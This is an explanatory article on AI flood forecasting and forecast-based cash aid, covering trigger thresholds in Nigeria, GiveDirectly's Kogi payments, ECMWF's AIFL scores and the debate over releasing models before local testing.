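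Some false alarms also waste less than others. A family that evacuates for nothing loses a week's work, but a family that receives cash before a flood that never comes still has the cash. Let *G* be the net gain from acting before a real flood and *W* the amount that a false alarm wastes. Acting pays when

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *G*)

which is the same rule as before if a false alarm wastes the whole cost. Suppose a $100 payment brings a net gain of $50 in a flood. If all $100 is wasted without a flood, the chance has to be above 67%. If the family gets $80 of benefit from the money anyway, the waste is $20 and a chance of 29% is enough. Cash is therefore a sensible thing to send on an uncertain forecast. False alarms have a delayed cost too, however. Li and colleagues warn that frequent ones erode trust, so people may stay put when the danger is real.

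### Triggers agreed before the flood season

An agency that starts this calculation when the river is already rising has little time left to raise money. Many aid organisations therefore agree months ahead on a trigger, a forecast value at which they release money or start a response. *Guidance* (2025), from OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, calls this anticipatory action. According to the definition OCHA uses, it works best when the partners agree on the trigger, the activities and the funding in advance. By September 2025, OCHA had coordinated such action for floods in seven countries.

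One of these schemes covers the Benue River in Adamawa State, in north-eastern Nigeria. allAfrica's *Nigeria Launches Plan to Prevent Floods During Rainy Season* describes a plan for a "trigger group" of meteorological and emergency agencies to bring the data together. The government and its partners approved the framework in July 2025, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025). Its thresholds apply to forecasts from GloFAS and from Flood Hub, Google's flood forecast website.

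The forecasts reached the thresholds on 7 September 2025. Anticipation Hub's *The UN and partners deliver anticipatory actions ahead of floods in Nigeria* (2025) reports that Nigeria's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed them and the UN released $7 million. The UN based its decision on a GloFAS forecast of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at Wuroboki within five days, according to the UN World Food Programme's (WFP) *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025). WFP paid each household about $135 within 72 hours. Counts of the people reached range from about 73,000 to 83,500.

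The flood came as predicted, according to OCHA's *Nigeria*, the report of a review workshop that November. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the trigger, because even a trigger with 32% precision would be right the first time about one time in three. The scheme also covered only four local government areas, while floods hit 112 across the region, according to WFP (2025).

WFP writes that the framework calls for 14 to 20 days' notice, but the payments were based on a forecast that covered only five days. If the water had arrived on the fifth day, some families would have had two days to use the money. The workshop's top priorities included an early review of the framework and "multi-layered triggers". Layered triggers would fit the cost-loss rule well, since agencies could send messages on an early, uncertain forecast and release cash when the flood looks more likely.

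### Checking a trigger against few past floods

Neither Anticipation Hub nor WFP gives a minimum share of floods that the Nigerian trigger had to catch, or a limit on false alarms. Past records would allow only a rough test of such a requirement. Twenty years of river records, for example, would contain about four 5-year floods. If a trigger meant for floods of that size would have caught three of the four, the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches would run from 19% to 99%.

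Triggers for rarer floods, such as Zambia's 20-year threshold, are even harder to check. There is a 36% chance that 20 years of records contain no 20-year flood (0.95²⁰). A tester could pool the floods of many rivers, as Li and colleagues did. Under Google's rules, the precision was 32% for 10-year floods and 21% for 50-year floods, so the precision for 20-year floods would probably fall between the two. For a warning to be worth acting on, the loss avoided would then have to be at least three to five times the cost of acting. These precision figures are averages over rivers worldwide, and Zambia's rivers may be harder or easier to predict.

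On a river without a gauge, an agency can run the model over past decades, list the dates when the trigger would have fired, and check whether anything flooded. Residents, local officials and relief records may help. Mitheu et al. (2023), in *Impact Based Flood Early Warning for Rural Livelihoods in Uganda*, compared a trigger based only on the flood hazard with one that also uses local information on impacts. For humanitarian purposes, both triggers fired at the same time. They suggest using the local information to validate the existing trigger. Like news reports, such records are better for confirming a flood than for ruling one out.

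### Cash before a flood in Kogi State

GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) describes another Nigerian scheme, in which Google's AI forecasts helped determine when people got paid. In May 2024, GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money directly to poor people, picked six of 41 wards in Kogi State using poverty figures, Google's historical flood data and advice from Nigeria's hydrological agency. The wards contain 53 communities, each of which becomes an island at high water.

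About 38,000 people registered by phone in two weeks. Staff then called and visited those who seemed to live in the right wards, and confirmed about 4,600 as eligible.

Specialists at JBA Global Resilience turned Google's flow forecasts into flood maps. Each community's trigger was a map showing 20% of the community's area under water. Staff checked the forecasts every day and compared them with residents' reports of the water level.

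GiveDirectly sent $105 each to 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October, and the flood peaked on 21 October. It had paused payments in two wards to check identities, so another 1,400 people got their money on 24 October, three days after the peak. In its summary, the charity counts everyone as paid before the peak, which is inconsistent with its dates. About 30% of recipients got help late for reasons unrelated to the forecast.

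Even the last of the early payments came 15 days before the flood peaked, and Google's forecasts extend only seven days ahead, so the payments must have followed forecasts of its early stages. This was still useful, since people reported building rafts for their food, stocking up on medicine and moving children to higher ground.

All 53 communities flooded, but they lie in one small area and flooded in the same season, so this is closer to one correct prediction than to 53. GiveDirectly had also chosen some of the most flood-prone wards in the state. A much simpler rule, paying everyone in those wards each September, would have been right that year too. To show that the forecasts improved on this rule, GiveDirectly would need several years of results, including years when the trigger didn't fire, for communities both inside and outside the scheme.

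The result also tests the forecasts and the residents together. GiveDirectly writes that residents helped catch early flooding that the AI alone might have missed. Systems other than Google's also gave warnings. According to the IFRC, the international Red Cross federation, the Nigerian Red Cross activated its own flood plan in the week of 9 September 2024, after forecasts from GloFAS and other sources.

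Recipients' weekly income rose from 4,500 to 10,000 naira after a second payment of $210. These figures compare people with their own earlier answers, so the end of the flood or the sale of a harvest could explain part of the rise.

The same charity uses a different trigger in Bangladesh, where it starts to help when forecasts show more than half of a village flooding, The Xylom reports. The charity plans to check these forecasts against river gauges. A 50% threshold should produce fewer false alarms than a 20% threshold, but it will miss more of the smaller floods.

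Cash can also make a forecast more valuable by helping families act on it. *From early warnings to anticipatory action* (Pelumi and Ogunwumi, 2026) describes families in Ibaji, the part of Kogi where GiveDirectly worked, who hear that a flood is coming but can't do what is needed in time. If a family can't afford to move its belongings, even a perfect warning prevents very little loss, so *L* in the cost-loss rule is close to zero however good the model is.

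### Testing with live weather data

A trigger can also fail because its threshold comes from one kind of weather data and the forecast from another. GloFAS takes its warning thresholds from its own simulation of past flows. In *Range-dependent thresholds for global flood early warning*, Alfieri, Zsoter and colleagues (2019) compared simulations made with reanalysis and with reforecasts, which meteorologists produce by running a current weather model for past dates. The reforecasts covered 21 years and extended up to six weeks ahead.

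The 20-year flood threshold from reanalysis was statistically consistent with all six weeks of forecasts at only 27% of points on the map, and at 44% it was inconsistent from the first week. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 cubic metres per second, but the forecasts run 15% low. A flood of 1,100 would then be forecast as 935, which is below the threshold, so no money would be released. Alfieri and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each week of lead time. This makes the system internally consistent, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts match the river's actual flow.

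ECMWF dealt with the same problem when training *AIFL*, its AI river model. The researchers compared wet-day rainfall in reanalysis with rainfall in archived one-day-ahead forecasts. In the median basin, the difference was 4.5% of the average wet-day rainfall. In the worst tenth of basins, it was more than about 12%. Large differences were more common in Africa and South America, where flow records are also scarce.

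They first trained the network on reanalysis and flow records from 18,588 basins for 1980 to 2019. They then trained it further on archived forecasts for 2016 to 2019, for which only 2,010 basins had suitable flow records. The median Kling-Gupta efficiency was 0.663 with both stages and 0.645 with archived forecasts alone. Mixing the two kinds of weather data in a single stage gave 0.604.

In a test on data from 2021 to 2024, the second stage barely changed the score for a typical river (the median change was −0.013), but it raised the mean from 0.21 to 0.44 by correcting some very bad failures. The score fell by more than 0.1 at 23% of basins. An agency that depends on one of those rivers would have been better off without the second stage, so agencies should check the results for their own rivers before adopting an update that improves the average.

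These scores are also close to a best case, because they use weather forecasts for only one day ahead. With ten-day weather forecasts, the median fell to 0.215. Beyond five days, the median NSE was negative, so the model did worse than predicting the average flow.

### No false alarms, and no warnings

ECMWF's announcement of *AIFL* says that the model gave no false alarms for floods at any return period up to 50 years, at the cost of missing some events. The figures in the revised paper are less impressive. The researchers scored the warnings with the model's own thresholds and again with measured ones, requiring the right day in both cases:

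| Return period | Precision, own thresholds | Recall, own thresholds | Precision, measured thresholds | Recall, measured thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 5 years | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 10 years | 1.00 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 20 years | 1.00 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

With the model's own thresholds, about 15% of warnings for the smaller floods were false. For floods at the 10-year level and above, the model raised no false alarms but also detected no floods, the same result as a model that never issues a warning. According to the paper's conclusion, the model identified about a third of 50-year floods, but the paper's table gives a recall of zero.

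The figures are probably medians over stations. With measured thresholds, the table gives 20-year warnings a precision of 0.12 and a recall of zero. A single set of counts can't produce both, because a recall of zero means no warning was correct, which would make precision zero too. The model may have correctly warned of a large flood at a few stations despite the zeros. The test covers less than four years, so most stations would not have had a 20-year flood.

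The results for 5-year floods are more useful. At a precision of 0.86, acting on a warning pays if the loss avoided is at least 1.2 times the cost, so these warnings could justify even an expensive evacuation. But the model warns of only one flood in seven, so a town would need another source of warnings for the rest.

The choice of threshold can also affect who gets paid. In January 2024, Storm Henk flooded the Belgian river station of Straimont. *AIFL* had predicted a flood six days ahead, with a peak of about 50 cubic metres per second, and the river reached 57. ECMWF's announcement calls this roughly a 20-year flood, which is correct on the model's own scale. It was about a 5-year flood by the gauge's records. The model rated it higher because its 20-year threshold at this station is about 30% too low. A relief fund with a 20-year trigger could have paid out for a fairly ordinary flood.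 The gap is much smaller at most stations, where the model's threshold averages about 90% of the measured one.

*AIFL* matched or beat Google's first model at 43% of the 1,218 stations they share, and beat it in 55% of basins under 1,000 square kilometres. *AIFL*'s median NSE was lower, at 0.52 against 0.62, perhaps because Google's model also receives rainfall data from satellites and rain gauges. The test was a good trial of live inputs, but it gives no evidence about ungauged rivers because the training data included flow records from every river tested.

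### What national services and health officials ask for

A national forecasting service usually wants to know whether a new model is better than the one it already runs. Nearing and Cohen report in *The next chapter in flood resilience* that, in a trial by the Czech Hydrometeorological Institute, Google's model produced forecasts comparable in quality to those of models that hydrologists had fitted to local rivers. Matching local models is a harder standard than beating GloFAS. However, this is Google's account and gives no scores, and a result from well-measured Czech rivers is weak evidence of how the model performs on rivers without gauges.

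The institute also wrote software that connects the model to Delft-FEWS, a platform that many flood forecasting agencies use. A service can therefore run Google's model alongside its own for a few flood seasons and compare the two, without issuing warnings based on Google's. Google has released the code, so a service can also train the model on flow records that it doesn't want to share. Running the two models side by side is probably the best trial available to a country with even a handful of gauges.

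Some forecasts are much easier to test on the quantity that users care about. In 2025, Indian farmers received AI forecasts of when the monsoon would begin, which matters to them because seed sown too early can die in a dry spell before the steady rains arrive. India has a long rainfall record, so researchers could screen the models on past onset dates before farmers received any forecasts. Each district has one onset a year, so 40 years of rainfall records provide 40 tests per district, while 40 years of river records contain only about two 20-year floods. Only years that the models didn't train on provide fair tests, but that still leaves far more tests than there are for large floods.

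Disease forecasts can be tested on many dates, but a health official may not be able to decide what to do from a case count alone. ICT&health's *Dashboard helps prepare for dengue and malaria outbreaks* (2026) describes a tool for Peru and Brazil, the Disease Incidence and Resource Estimator (DIRE). Researchers at the University of California San Diego built it with UNICEF and the company New Light Technologies. They asked future users what would be useful and showed many versions of the tool to Peru's disease control centre, Brazil's dengue programme and UNICEF staff.

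DIRE predicts cases for the current month and the next two, and flags the areas where the forecast is most uncertain. It then estimates how many staff, vaccine doses and fumigation kits each area will need and what they will cost, which gives officials the cost side of the cost-loss rule. The tool is still in a soft launch, and the article gives no accuracy figures for it. Accuracy against reported cases would also be a better test for some supplies than for others. A clinic needs medicine for the patients who come, so reported cases are a reasonable target. But fumigation also has to reach the mosquitoes that infect people who don't go to a clinic. An area with few clinics may report only a small share of its cases, so it could get too little fumigation even if the forecast matches the reports perfectly.

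### Release now or test first?

Li and colleagues set out four stages for an AI model that people will rely on. Developers should build the model by good practice, then evaluate it with scores that suit its intended use. This evaluation should check how much the results depend on the testers' choices and compare the model with the best system already in use where the model will be used. Developers should then test the model in that setting, and deploy it only after that test. By this standard, Li and colleagues consider Google's worldwide release premature.

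Google has instead released its forecasts widely with a disclaimer. Its *Flood Hub* describes flood conditions as "approximate" and for information only, and tells visitors to check official sources. In *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, Matias and Brandt (2026) say the forecasts cover around 150 countries and more than two billion people, and emphasise that the model works in areas without river gauges.

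The label is good advice for somebody in a country with a working flood service, but many ungauged rivers may have no official forecast to check. The label also doesn't describe how some organisations use the forecasts. GiveDirectly and the Nigerian framework both built triggers on them. Before any money was sent, residents checked the forecast in Kogi and national agencies checked it in Adamawa. These checks were a limited version of the test in local use that Li and colleagues ask for, carried out during a real emergency. Google's *How AI flood forecasting can help communities in need* describes a similar case in Somalia in late 2023. Google gave the International Committee of the Red Cross daily forecasts for 20 locations from a system it was still testing, and the Red Cross used them to warn people and protect health centres.

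The main argument for early release is that delay causes deaths too. Suppose a developer spends five more years testing a model while 1,000 villages have no flood warnings. In that time, the villages would have about 500 floods of the size each expects once in ten years. With a recall of 34% and a precision of 32%, the model would have given 531 warnings, of which 170 would have been right and 361 wrong.

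Whether the delay does harm depends on what the villages would have done with the warnings. With the invented costs from earlier, text messages would have avoided $3.4 million in losses for about $106,000, while evacuations would have avoided $25.5 million in losses but cost $31.9 million. The delay therefore does harm if the villages would have used the warnings to send messages, but saves money if they would have evacuated. The messages would have been worth sending even with the strict scores of 6% recall and 7% precision.

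Evidence from Bangladesh suggests that early help works when the forecast is right. In July 2020, aid agencies sent cash under rules that used local and global flood models. The Center for Global Development estimates that the money arrived about three months earlier than in a similar response the year before. In *The importance of being early?*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) studied households that received cash five days before the flood peak. These households lost fewer assets and were better off both during the flood and three months later. But the study covers only one flood, so it can't show how often the forecasts are right.

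Aid scheduled for after a flood can also arrive much later than planned. The International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners* describes a trial in north-eastern Nigeria in which one payment due after the 2022 flood arrived about two months late because the flood season was long and staff couldn't reach the area.

A bad model can do harm, so the argument for early release doesn't apply to every model. If people in a village already watch the river and leave when it rises, a forecast that wrongly shows no danger might persuade them to stay. The argument is strongest where people have no other warning and the forecast only adds an easy precaution to what they already do.

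Waiting five years wouldn't show whether forecasts for an ungauged river are accurate, because nobody would be measuring the flow. An agency could instead start by sending warnings by text message, save a dated copy of every forecast, and pay someone in each village to record when the river overflows its banks. Across 1,000 villages, five years of records would include several hundred 10-year floods to compare with the forecasts, and the agency could then decide whether the warnings are good enough to justify more expensive action.
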